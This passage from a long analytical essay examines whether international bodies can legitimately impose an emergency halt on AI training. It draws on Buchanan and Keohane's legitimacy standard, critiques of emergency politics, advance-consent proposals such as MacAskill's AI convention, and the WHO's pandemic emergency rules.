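Experts disagree widely about the daily risk, which the calculation treats as a known number. This estimate matters more than anything else in the calculation, and the governments that want the rule would probably supply it. With these figures, they could justify acting after 3 days by claiming that the yearly risk was 30%, and other states would have little time to check.

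It also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. A bad rule that causes a loss of 1 unit in each of ten countries counts the same as one that causes a loss of 10 in a single country. Scharpf argues that voters in some European states can authorise their governments to agree to common rules, but not to impose special sacrifices on the citizens of another state. The halt is formally a common rule, but one or two countries outside the pair that wrote it might bear most of the losses.

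Some bad rules could make the danger worse. A halt, for example, might drive training into secret facilities or lead laboratories to rush their runs before it takes effect. If one bad rule in ten causes a catastrophe before anyone can correct it, the expected losses in the low-risk case with correctable rules become about 3.7, 2.8 and 5.6, so 21 days is best again. Correction can replace deliberation only when governments notice the mistake while they can still undo the harm.

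Finally, the calculation leaves out the value of having a say. Someone who cares mainly about results could add a cost for excluding people, which would favour longer deliberation. Many defenders of participation would reject this, because they don't see a say in the rules as one more benefit to weigh. The two sides disagree about whether people's moral judgement deserves respect in itself, even when it is mistaken, which Lefkowitz considers the most prominent division among theorists of authority. If that judgement does deserve respect in itself, the government with the day-30 laboratory has a complaint about the halt even if its own estimate of the danger is wrong.

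## The standard that combines consent, benefit and openness to revision

Buchanan and Keohane think that neither participation nor results can make a global institution legitimate alone. Their complex standard requires some of each, along with enough openness for outsiders to check the institution and press it to change. It has three parts:

- the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights
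- three substantive conditions: minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and institutional integrity
- three "epistemic virtues", which concern the information an institution produces and its openness to criticism

This standard is deliberately less demanding than justice. People disagree too much about what justice requires for it to serve as a common test. Even if they agreed, refusing to support any institution that fell short would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs institutions that work.

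### Consent and the three substantive conditions

Buchanan and Keohane require consent to be ongoing, perhaps through periodic reaffirmation of the founding treaty. National parliaments must also be able to review what the institution does.

An institution is minimally morally acceptable if it does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security, subsistence, and freedom from slavery and forced occupations. The authors would expect more of institutions as people become clearer about which rights institutions should protect. But they warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. For example, a body that halted AI training would not be illegitimate merely because it did nothing to bring existing AI systems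 to poorer countries. A critic would first have to show that the body had a duty to provide them.

An institution fails the condition of comparative benefit only if there is a better alternative that is feasible, morally acceptable and not too hard to switch to. A short deadline makes the condition easier to meet, since nobody can build a better institution in 21 days. The same institution might fail it a year later, when governments have had time to design an alternative.

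An institution lacks integrity when its conduct repeatedly and seriously departs from its own procedures or stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the Oil-for-Food Programme of the 1990s, in which the United Nations let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane think the most damning charge is that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's procedures for accountability.

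Comparative benefit is about what an institution achieves now, while integrity gives people some confidence that it will still work if its goals change. A body that acted on early evidence of danger would probably have to change its goals as more evidence came in.

The three substantive conditions are what the philosopher John Rawls called "counting principles". An institution's claim to legitimacy strengthens as it satisfies more of them, and satisfies them more fully. Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, objects that this leaves no clear line between legitimate and illegitimate institutions. This is awkward for a government deciding whether to stop a laboratory's run. A standard with degrees could still help, because a strong claim might justify complying even when the burden is considerable, and a weak one only when the burden is small.

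### What outsiders need to know

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the substantive conditions, because it may hide the facts or publish them in a form nobody can use. They also disagree about what the institution should do. The epistemic virtues are meant to address both problems.

A legitimate institution must produce reliable information about whatever states need to coordinate on. For a halt to AI training, this would include the exact limit and a way to measure training runs against it. The institution must also have narrow transparency, which means making accurate information about how it works available. The people currently entitled to judge it must be able to get this information without unreasonable effort or expense and understand it, and they need a motive to use it. Sending a small foreign ministry ten thousand pages of computing records on day 20 would not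 help it judge the institution.

The most demanding virtue is the capacity to revise the terms of accountability: which standards apply, who applies them and whose interests those people represent. This requires broad transparency, so that people with no official role can get information and use it to challenge the institution's goals. Officials must publicly justify at least their most controversial and consequential policies, and give critics the chance to respond in time. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the "notice and comment" procedure of national administrative law, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments before adopting the final version.

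Openness also helps outsiders judge an institution when they don't know whether it is solving its problem. They can usually tell whether it is withholding the information they would need to find out. The authors compare them to a used-car buyer whose seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. If an institution persistently refuses to cooperate, outsiders may presume that it is illegitimate.

Somebody outside the institution has to check this information, combine it and explain it. The standard relies on campaign groups and other independent organisations to do this, though each may know only a little. For example, an energy analyst might notice that a supposedly idle data centre is using a lot of power, while a former employee knows what is running there. Officials cannot predict when someone will combine such facts, so they have a reason to behave well. Legitimacy therefore depends partly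 on whether an institution has capable critics, and one set up last week may not have them.

Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge a drawback of openness, citing the political scientist David Stasavage's point that negotiators who bargain in public tend to take aggressive positions, which makes talks more likely to collapse. They still favour a very strong presumption of openness, which good reasons can override. On this view, the two governments in the 21-day case could reasonably bargain in private, but would need a further reason to keep their evidence secret afterwards.

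### Applying the standard to a body that acts in days

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for lasting institutions. They ask whether an institution *persists* in injustice, whether there is a *pattern* of misconduct and whether consent is *ongoing*. They also distinguish their work from that of the legal scholar Thomas Franck, who wrote more about the legitimacy of rules than of institutions. They don't discuss rules made in days, so applying their standard to such rules means extending it.

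| Part of the standard | What a body can show on the day it makes the rule | What only its later conduct can show |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democracies joined its founding treaty, and some voted for the rule | Democracies still support the rule once they know its effects |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The text does not require violations of basic rights | The body stops any violations that the rule causes |
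| Comparative benefit | Nobody could set up a better arrangement in time | No better arrangement has become feasible since |
| Institutional integrity | The body followed its own procedures this time | It keeps following them and pursues the goals it announced |
| Epistemic virtues | It publishes a clear rule with reasons and evidence | It answers critics and changes course when they are right |

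A new body can satisfy some of these conditions too easily. It has no record, so it can't show a pattern of misconduct, and a body that dissolved itself on day 22 had little time to persist in any. Outsiders should give it little credit for meeting such conditions.

An established body like the Security Council can be judged on its record. If it is legitimate, states have some reason to comply with its rules even when they think a particular rule is hasty or mistaken. But the Council's record is mixed. The Oil-for-Food findings raised doubts about its legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane add that stopping large-scale human rights violations is now one of its main goals, and that its legitimacy would be in further doubt if its way of making decisions left it unable to do so.

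### The exception for extraordinary circumstances

Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution might fail one or two of the three substantive conditions and still be legitimate. This could happen when:

- no alternative institution is feasible and accessible
- the situation without any institution would be grim enough
- there is reason to believe that the institution has the resources and the political will to correct the fault

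For example, people might reasonably treat an institution that lacks integrity as legitimate if it does much to protect basic human rights and the alternatives are even less acceptable. The authors would not extend this tolerance to an institution that abuses human rights while gradually liberalising trade.

The exception fits emergencies well in some respects, because a deadline rules out most alternatives and a serious danger makes having no institution grim. Governments can argue about both points on day 21, but they would have to consider less drastic options, such as the two governments pausing only their own laboratories.

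It is harder to judge whether the institution will correct its faults, since on day 21 nobody has seen it try. A promise to do so is weak evidence because any institution can make one. Better evidence would include a budget for reviewing the rule, reviewers who do not work for the governments that wrote it, and a history of correcting earlier mistakes. The exception requires only a reason to believe that correction will follow, so an institution could be legitimate on day 21 and lose its legitimacy months later by ignoring a fault it had the means to fix.

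The exception is also too narrow to help much when a government is in a hurry, because it applies to the substantive conditions, whereas haste mostly damages consent and openness. The consent requirement is somewhat flexible, since it is a presumption, and the authors think that what people expect of an institution should depend partly on the value of its benefits and on the alternatives. But openness is hard to give up, because outsiders need it to judge whether correction is likely. If a body classified its evidence and appointed no reviewers, outsiders would have little reason to think that the exception applied.

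### Whether international organisations can learn

In *Governing with Limited Learning Capacity* (2024), the legal scholar Ming-Sung Kuo argues that international organisations are badly equipped to learn from crises. He mainly criticises the idea that their expertise makes them legitimate, but his argument is also a problem for the exception, which depends on correction.

In his account, democratic states ordinarily learn through free debate, the separation of powers and elections, which let voters replace a government whose policies have failed. These processes are slow, so in a crisis a state can use its sovereign power to demand information from society. International organisations have no elections and generally lack the power to demand information.

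Kuo illustrates the problem with cases from the COVID-19 pandemic and the euro crisis. Early in the pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) lacked first-hand knowledge of the outbreak in China and had neither the resources nor the mandate to obtain it. During the euro crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) pressed very quickly for long-term spending reforms, with little knowledge of how they would affect people's lives. He cites the Greek referendum of 2015 as evidence that local resistance barely changed the IMF's approach.

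His third case is Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required all member states to act against terrorism, including by making terrorist acts crimes in their own law. Kuo argues that sound general rules of this kind need wide deliberation, which should have covered, for instance, how freezing bank accounts would affect countries that depend on money sent home by workers abroad. A council of fifteen states was poorly placed to raise such questions, and he says the Council has no means of correcting errors after a decision.

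Taken literally, this last claim is too strong, because the Council can amend or end its own resolutions. But outsiders cannot easily make it do so, and lawyers dispute whether the International Court of Justice may review its decisions. A body enforcing a halt to AI training could also face the WHO's problem, since it would depend on governments and companies to report training runs they might prefer to hide.

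Buchanan and Keohane could answer that outside critics and national parliaments supply the missing feedback. Kuo doubts that campaign groups and experts can do this, because they tend to concentrate on single issues, while elections bring together information about how a complicated policy affects different people. His objection seems stronger for the IMF's reforms, which affected a whole society, than for a halt to AI training. Specialists could check whether laboratories had stopped and whether the limit was sensible, but they would be less help in deciding who should bear the losses. Elections are also a slow way to correct a rule made in 21 days, since most governments face voters only every few years.

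Kuo doesn't think giving international organisations the powers of a state would solve the problem. They would need something like a world constitution, and no world society exists to support one, so their legitimacy would suffer further. If he is right, governments using the exception should rely as little as possible on the institution's ability to learn. A fixed end date would help, because the rule would lapse even if the institution had learned nothing.

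### Whether more information can settle a political conflict

In *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) criticises the complex standard, arguing that Buchanan and Keohane mistake political disagreement for a lack of knowledge, which makes better information look like the solution. He gives the example of an institution that prevents irregular migration, which might benefit governments in both rich and poor countries while harming the people who want to migrate. Someone must decide whose benefits count before judging whether the institution passes the test of comparative benefit, and the same is true of any claim to output legitimacy.

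This criticism is partly unfair to Buchanan and Keohane, who treat moral disagreement and uncertainty as separate problems and acknowledge disputes about how fairly rich countries treat poor ones. They don't claim that information will end these disputes, and they want institutions to give people a way to keep arguing about them. But Karlsson Schaffer also asks who may help revise the terms of accountability, and who decides when the participants cannot agree. Buchanan and Keohane give no clear answer. In the 21-day case, the two governments would decide by default.

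He also says that they treat accountability as a matter of giving reasons, when it ultimately depends on the power to punish. Their definition does include sanctions, which they expect national legislatures to impose, but a parliament can punish only its own government. Choe raises the related problem that the standard does not directly require impartial review or fair dealing and offers few means of enforcement. A body could add an independent review panel some weeks after making a rule, but the panel would not be very independent if the two governments chose its members.

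Karlsson Schaffer is more persuasive about democratic consent. Buchanan and Keohane themselves doubt that weak democracies consent freely, so it is unclear why that consent should be necessary. One possible answer is that outsiders can learn more from a state's refusal than from its agreement. A weak state that stays out of an institution even when doing so badly hurts it probably has a serious objection. But this doesn't answer Karlsson Schaffer's question about how to weigh one democracy against another, such as India against Iceland. If five democracies on the Council voted for the halt and India opposed it from outside, the standard would not settle whether democratic states had consented.

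He suggests treating the standard as a list of values that may conflict and that people must balance using political judgement. He also suggests a simpler requirement from the philosopher Bernard Williams, that those who hold political power must be able to justify it to each person subject to it. This requirement would at least make the two governments address the engineers and the countries that lose most, but it would not make a justification any easier to find in 21 days.

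### Whether the standard should depend on the institution's job

Another objection is that institutions with different functions need different standards. Kuo's account of the Security Council supports this. The Council's designers cared more about a quick response than broad representation, because they expected it to act against a particular threat and lift its measures once the threat had passed. General rules that apply to every state for years require wider participation. The Council's fifteen members might therefore have the right to stop three named training runs for 60 days, but not to set a permanent worldwide limit.

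Buchanan and Keohane recognise that some institutions have a larger role in securing human rights than others, and their counting principles allow for different circumstances. But they want an account general enough to cover all global institutions, partly so that people who disagree about justice can still coordinate their support.

A standard that varied completely by function would also be easy to abuse, since governments could describe a lasting rule as a temporary response to danger so that it faced lower requirements. Even a rule honestly described as temporary may end up lasting. Kuo observes that after the Cold War the Council's coercive measures tended to outlast their immediate causes and become permanent.

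## The view that emergency rule-making is itself the danger

Some political scientists argue that governing by emergency is dangerous in itself, because officials who claim extra powers in a crisis often keep them. Kuo observes that the Security Council's coercive measures tend to outlast their causes. If so, judging one rule at a time may miss a larger problem. On this view, what the two governments and the Council could do after the 21-day halt matters more than whether they put the limit in the right place.

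Two of the main critics are Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, who compares international organisations, and Jonathan White, whose book *Politics of Last Resort* is about the European Union. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (2021), Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues debate both men's work, and the two reply. In this debate, emergency politics means officials breaking legal rules or established norms, supposedly for a short time, and justifying this as a necessary response to an exceptional and urgent threat.

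### How a temporary power becomes a lasting one

In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) calls the sudden growth of an organisation's powers in a crisis an "authority leap". Scholars had mostly studied mission creep, in which an organisation's staff slowly stretch their instructions without member states noticing. A leap happens quickly and in the open, usually with the support of the most powerful members.

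On this view, the danger begins when officials declare a threat to survival. Objections about rights or procedure then look like distractions, and the only effective objection is that the threat is not real. Outsiders can rarely show this, because the officials have most of the information. Colombia sat on the Security Council when the Council passed its counter-terrorism resolution in 2001, and a Colombian diplomat later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

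An international organisation that makes emergency rules claims powers it doesn't ordinarily have. It may take over work that belongs to other institutions, for example by making general laws when its job is to deal with particular conflicts. It may also override the rights of those it governs, such as a state's right to stay out of a treaty. Most national constitutions say how a government may use emergency powers. Hardly any international organisation has such rules, although the Security Council's powers under the UN Charter come close, so officials tend to improvise while insisting that they are acting normally.

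After the crisis, those who gained power try to keep it and those who lost it try to get it back. Kreuder-Sonnen calls the result a ratchet if the first group succeeds and a rollback if the second does. He thinks a ratchet is more likely in international organisations for two reasons. An organisation rarely takes emergency powers against the wishes of its strongest members, so those members are usually among the winners and can block a reversal. International law also changes through practice, so a breach of the rules can become a precedent if enough states support it.

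The 21-day halt would itself depend on an earlier ratchet. The Council first claimed the power to make general laws for all states in 2001, to fight terrorism. Some governments objected when it used that power again in 2004, but they had mostly stopped objecting by 2014. The two governments could therefore use it for the halt.

Monika Heupel, a contributor to the debate, describes how organisations make new powers seem normal. They work with respected institutions, copy familiar procedures such as regular reporting, and give potential opponents a reason to cooperate. A body enforcing the halt might offer its critics seats on an expert group. This could be sensible, since the body would need their knowledge, but it could also weaken the independent criticism that Buchanan and Keohane's standard relies on.

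The critics disagree about what makes emergency rule undemocratic. White argues that it shields important decisions from public debate and control. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi replies that Germany's government stayed quite close to its voters' views during the euro crisis. In an early 2012 survey, Germans opposed bailouts for indebted countries by 61% to 28%. He thinks the problem was that each government answered only to its own nation. Kreuder-Sonnen and White respond that following opinion polls is not enough, because people also need time to deliberate and organise opposition. Both criticisms could apply to the halt, even if it were popular in the two countries that wrote it.

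### The emergency trap

Emergency powers may also lead to more emergencies. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) calls this the "emergency trap". Once an organisation has emergency powers, it can declare the next emergency more easily because the legal basis already exists. Officials also have more reason to declare one, since doing so extends their authority and people may blame them if they wait and something terrible happens.

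Proponents of this view cite the WHO, which gained permanent emergency powers after the SARS outbreak of 2003 and used them in 2009 for a swine flu outbreak that turned out to be rather mild. The case shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence that it is common. The new flu had killed an unusual number of young adults, so officials may have made a reasonable mistake. An organisation that never declared an emergency unnecessarily would probably miss some real ones.

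It would be hard to tell whether a body enforcing the halt was expanding its authority for its own sake. Suppose it lowered the limit on computing power after a year, then asked for authority over smaller laboratories. It might have a good reason, because better training methods could let developers build an equally dangerous system with less computing power. Outsiders would need to see the evidence for each expansion to judge whether it was justified.

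### What decides between a ratchet and a rollback

In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an article for E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends on which side can convince its audience about proportionality, meaning whether the benefits of the emergency measures justify the harms. Success depends less on eloquence than on circumstances that make a side's claims credible. The last column of the table applies his theory to the halt.

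| Claim | When people tend to believe it | The halt after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The power is still necessary | The crisis seems serious and persistent | Fairly credible, since nobody can easily show that the danger has passed |
| The power works | There are clear signs of success | Hard to show, since a year without disaster proves little |
| The power costs too much | It violates widely recognised rights of individuals | Hard to argue, since the costs fall mainly on states and companies |

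On this theory, the halt would probably last. Its supporters could not prove that it worked, but its opponents would struggle to make others care about a foreign company's idle computers.

Kreuder-Sonnen compares two of the Council's powers. After 2001 its general lawmaking became normal, but its blacklisting of terrorism suspects, who had no legal remedy, met growing resistance until the Council accepted some limits. Most permanent members, including the United States, wanted to keep both powers, so differences in state power cannot explain why only one survived intact. He thinks the blacklists were harder to defend because they violated basic individual rights and because public fear of terrorism had faded.

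Access to courts may also explain part of the difference. The European Union's Court of Justice struck down European measures implementing the blacklists, but a government that objects to a general law from the Council has no obvious court to go to. If access to courts matters, a company that could challenge the halt in its own country might achieve more than a government that opposed the halt.

### Who sets the deadline

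The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later supported the Nazis, argued in the 1920s that the sovereign is whoever decides when normal law no longer applies. He treated the emergency as a fact. Steffek, another contributor to the debate, points out that Kreuder-Sonnen and White instead treat it partly as rhetoric officials use to push through what they want. In their reply, Kreuder-Sonnen and White accept that a crisis such as COVID-19 can leave even well-meaning officials feeling they have little choice, but insist that officials still choose which harms to prevent first and whose interests to protect.

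Negotiators can create some of the urgency themselves. Koenig-Archibugi argues that bargaining governments tend to leave the main decisions until the last minute, because each wants to look tough to its own public and to the other side. In the 21-day case, the two delegations might refuse to compromise for 18 days and then tell other governments that there was no time to consult them.

The people who cause a threat can also set the deadline for responding to it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a United Nations panel on AI, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but claim to be locked in a race, according to the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak, in *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, quotes his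 answer that "the race is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices".

Bengio described the threat as unprecedented and called for binding international rules, so his speech was itself an appeal to emergency. He argued that governments should not accept the companies' account of why they cannot slow down.

A race can result from companies' choices and still be hard for any one company to leave. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down but fear doing so alone. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, promised at the same meeting that his company would slow down as much as safety required, but said that the risks were too big for one company to manage. Governments can reduce this difficulty by making all companies in their countries slow down together.

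### When a deadline can be moved

Officials cannot postpone the spread of a new virus, but somebody has to decide to start a training run and to keep paying for it, so someone can always move a deadline set by the next run.

### Safeguards on declaring an emergency

The simplest safeguard is for governments to postpone the deadline before they claim any new powers. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, proposes slowing AI development first, to give governments time to build ways of detecting secret projects, testing for dangerous capabilities and responding jointly to incidents. Binding rules and a body to enforce them would come later.

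Whether this is possible depends on who controls the next training run. According to the article, the United States holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. If these were the two governments in the 21-day case, pausing their own laboratories would slow most of the race. They could still argue for an urgent rule covering the day-30 run, but their case for a rule covering every future run in every country would be much weaker.

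Some deadlines are fixed. If criminals had already stolen and copied a dangerous model, pausing development would not give anyone more time, but halting training would not solve the problem either.

Where governments do need emergency powers, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen propose that one body declare the emergency and another decide the response, whereas the WHO's director-general does both after hearing from an expert committee. They also propose rules that limit the available measures in advance, and a political or legal review afterwards. The two governments in the 21-day case would judge the danger and write the response, and if both had permanent seats, they could veto any attempt to lift it. A scientific panel could assess the danger separately, perhaps within a few days if it already had access to the evidence.

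Heath (2016), a lawyer, explains in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* why handing the question to experts would not be enough. Experts need time and open argument to establish the facts, but a crisis forces someone to act before they have finished. Declaring an emergency also involves political judgement. A panel might estimate that a training run had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, but whether that risk justifies stopping the run is not a purely scientific question. Heath warns that combining scientific and political judgement badly can produce decisions that seem justified on neither ground.

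He proposes three principles for designing emergency institutions: "managed decentralization", "epistemic openness" and "forced dissent". For the halt, forced dissent could mean paying a group of specialists to argue against the two governments' evidence before the Council votes. This would take days rather than months and help smaller states that have no specialists of their own.

Officials should also have to explain why their measures are proportionate. Kreuder-Sonnen puts this in terms of input and output legitimacy, arguing that the loss of participation must bring benefits that less harmful measures could not achieve. The two governments would therefore have to explain why pausing only their own laboratories would not be enough. Even a good explanation would justify only a temporary measure, because he thinks permanent powers need some form of democratic approval. A fixed end date would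 force governments to seek that approval or let the halt lapse.

Courts can enforce such limits, at least in some states. Astrid Séville, writing with Heupel and colleagues in 2021, notes that Germany's government mostly kept its pandemic restrictions within the constitution, and that courts sometimes ruled against it. But another contributor, Markus Patberg, warns that judges often defer to governments during a crisis because they lack information and fear making things worse. Judges reviewing the halt would face both problems, even if governments agreed on a court with authority over it.

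### The cost of refusing emergency powers

The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar rejects the sharp division between normal and exceptional times in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009). She argues that safety matters in normal times and that rights and accountability still matter in a crisis, although the balance between these values may change. On this view, officials cannot excuse an abuse merely by pointing to an emergency, and critics cannot assume that every emergency power betrays normal values.

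Denying an organisation emergency powers can also lead to deaths. Kreuder-Sonnen himself thinks the WHO saved lives during SARS by going beyond its mandate, and that emergency powers can help organisations act when disagreement among states would otherwise paralyse them. He contrasts SARS with the WHO's failure in the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The Ebola example shows the harm of doing too little, but not that the WHO lacked authority, since it had held permanent emergency powers for years by then.

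Sometimes the public, rather than officials, wants emergency action. Kreuder-Sonnen and White point out that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands pressed reluctant governments to act. They call this "emergency politics from below". A frightened public might similarly demand a halt to AI training from governments that would prefer to let their companies continue.

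These replies are persuasive against anyone who would refuse all emergency powers, but most of the critics would accept some. Kreuder-Sonnen would allow a proportionate measure of last resort, which might include a temporary order to stop the day-30 run. The two governments might answer that another laboratory would start a similar run on day 40, and that the Council could not keep voting on runs one at a time. That is a reason for a general rule, but a series of temporary orders would at least give governments time to negotiate one.

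## The view that consent should be given before the emergency

Governments can negotiate an emergency procedure long before they need it, agreeing on what triggers it, what a body may then do and where that body's powers end. When an emergency comes, the body acts within days, and parliaments later approve what it did or let the measure expire. People take part about as much as they would in an ordinary treaty, but mostly before the emergency and partly after it.

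If governments had done this before the 21-day case, the country with the day-30 laboratory might have spent two years arguing about the limit, the length of a halt and who judges the danger. It might still have disliked the halt, but it could not have complained that two other governments had just invented the procedure.

### Deliberating before the crisis

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2012), the American critic Elaine Scarry rejects the idea that fast action leaves no time for thought. In an interview quoted by The Fortnightly Review, she says that people can deliberate about protocols and laws in advance, which "allows us to act very quickly".

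The political theorist Bonnie Honig (2014), in *Three Models of Emergency Politics*, describes Scarry's examples. People who have learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation don't look for an expert when a stranger's heart stops. Communities in Saskatchewan, Canada, have contracts to help each other in floods, fires and droughts, and rehearse every year. The contracts specify who brings what, because otherwise everyone might bring a shovel and nobody a rope. Switzerland supports bomb shelters for all its inhabitants, whereas the United States built them for its leaders.

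Scarry uses the American shelters to show that consent has practical value. A president can fire nuclear weapons without asking the public, but he needs other drivers to let him through if he has to reach a shelter along a crowded road. Nobody has asked or trained them to do so. A halt to AI training would similarly depend on engineers and data-centre operators in many countries, who might cooperate more readily with a procedure they had practised.

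But people can rehearse a procedure without having consented to it. The Christian Century's review of Scarry's book points out that the United States has elaborate routines for waging nuclear war but almost none for protecting the population from one. Scarry's argument therefore depends on who helps write the procedure as well as how often people practise it.

Consent given in advance also works best for dangers that people can describe beforehand. Honig contrasts Scarry's examples with the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, which was unprecedented and largely ignored by the American government. Activists had to protest to make officials treat it as an emergency. A procedure for halting large training runs might likewise be useless if the danger came from many small runs, or if the governments that had to start it didn't want to.

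### A convention on the intelligence explosion

The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) sketches a plan of this kind for AI in *Idea*, a short note for the research organisation Forethought. He proposes a convention to govern the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The note is work in progress, and he doesn't currently plan to take it further.

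The plan begins with a threshold, and a panel of leading experts decides whether the world has crossed it. Technical benchmarks, which could cover AI capabilities, investment in AI and the wider economy, serve only as guidelines. The threshold has to come before AI systems seriously threaten human control and before any country becomes too powerful for others to pressure, but late enough that politicians can see what is about to happen and AI systems can help them deliberate.

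The United States would pledge beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel had decided. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing models. The very long agenda would include limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

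MacAskill argues that a threshold turns a gradual process, in which no one has to act on any particular day, into a definite event. The leading country gives up little by pausing for a month if its lead is longer than that. People who know a convention is coming also have a reason to prepare for it, much as drafters often do most of the work on a constitution before the constitutional convention meets.

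He concedes that the United States would probably still make the decisions. He compares this to the United Nations, whose Charter he says the United States wrote almost entirely. He considered giving other countries more power but thinks this would be much less politically feasible. He also concedes that the plan doesn't help if the change takes only days or weeks, though he thinks this is very unlikely. Even then, governments that had already made their agreements could start the pause as soon as the panel announced its decision.

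The plan obtains consent beforehand only for the pause and leaves governments a month to write the treaties. The Uruguay Round, which was mostly about trade, took seven years. A small country's delegates would have the same trouble as in the 21-day case, but on a dozen subjects at once and with only a right to give input. MacAskill suggests that the convention could run longer if needed, which would help, but his argument that the pause has little downside holds only while the pause is shorter than the American lead.

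The panel would also have a lot of power, and the note leaves open who would appoint it. If the United States did not choose the panel's members, the plan would at least separate declaring the emergency from responding to it, as Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen recommend. Scarry offers a different model. According to The Paris Review's *The Art of Nonfiction No. 12*, she once analysed the emergency brake on American trains as an ideal model of consent, because any passenger can pull it. Applied to AI, this might mean that any ten governments could start a short pause. Some would raise false alarms, perhaps to slow down a rival. But starting a pause would not let them decide what happens next, and governments can more easily agree in advance to a power that narrow.

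### Whether governments will agree before a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that governments are unlikely to make binding agreements on AI in calm conditions. The United States and China put national advantage first, and most other countries worry more about losing access to the technology than about regulating it. Rapid progress may become feasible only when a crisis makes the consequences of inaction unacceptable. The paper's precedents include the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, after which governments agreed on nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

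A crisis is not enough by itself, and the paper treats COVID-19 as a warning. Wilkinson and colleagues think that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when:

- the harm is undeniable
- it affects all the major powers equally
- it falls in a field where people already trust the technical experts
- institutions for coordinating a response already exist

The 21-day case meets few of these conditions. The two governments act on a forecast, before anyone has been harmed, and experts disagree about the danger. The paper's argument applies better to a halt that follows a disaster than to a halt meant to prevent one.

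If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, governments are least willing to consent before an emergency, which is also the best time to ask them. They propose preparing "off-the-shelf" treaties that governments can adopt when a crisis comes, with modular parts to suit different crises and "red lines" that activate particular measures. Their example is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which covers hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. An American-led draft was ready years before governments adopted the amendment in 2016. For AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* already provides a draft treaty.

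A draft saves time, but it doesn't commit anyone. Governments that have discussed one for years will understand it and may have corrected its mistakes, but this does more to improve the process than to provide consent. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that drafters could leave difficult questions about enforcement, sharing burdens and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the treaty. This makes a draft easier to write, but the country with the day-30 laboratory cares most about those questions, and governments would have to settle them during the crisis.

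Small states still have a good reason to join the drafting. According to the paper, after the 2008 financial crisis developing countries had little influence over new financial rules made largely in institutions that rich countries dominated. A government that helped write the only draft available on day 1 has more influence than one that first sees the text on day 19.

Governments might also start with smaller commitments. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks (2024)* reports that experts at a meeting proposed international emergency preparedness agreements, under which national AI safety authorities would commit to measures such as registering models. These agreements would give officials the information to judge whether a halt was necessary, but would not authorise one.

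### A power agreed beforehand in global health

Governments have already agreed on emergency powers for disease outbreaks. The International Health Regulations are binding rules adopted through the WHO, and amendments of 2024 added the "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amended text. A pandemic emergency is an international health emergency, caused by a communicable disease, that:

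- has spread widely to several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action

The director-general can therefore declare an emergency before the worst harm happens, and a rule on AI would need to allow the same. The last condition leaves a lot to judgement, since people are usually arguing about whether the world must act quickly.

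Before declaring an international health emergency, the director-general consults the country where the outbreak is. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the director-general consults an expert committee and may declare the emergency without the country's agreement. The temporary recommendations that follow expire after three months. The director-general can extend them for up to three months at a time. All member states sit in the World Health Assembly, and the recommendations can't continue beyond its second annual meeting after the emergency began.

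An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was an early test. On 17 May 2026 the director-general declared an international emergency but found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). He had consulted both countries' health ministers but had not yet convened the expert committee. In remarks on the WHO (2026) website, he said that no director-general had done this before and that the situation was urgent. The episode partly supports both sides. The procedure was quick, and having a higher category available didn't lead the director-general to use it. But he also postponed an outside check the first time he thought there was no time for it.

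The power is weak compared with the 21-day halt. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* stresses that the director-general's recommendations remain non-binding. Some governments had proposed making them binding, but a review committee advised against it and thought that recommendations might work better in an emergency if they were not mandatory (WHO, 2023).

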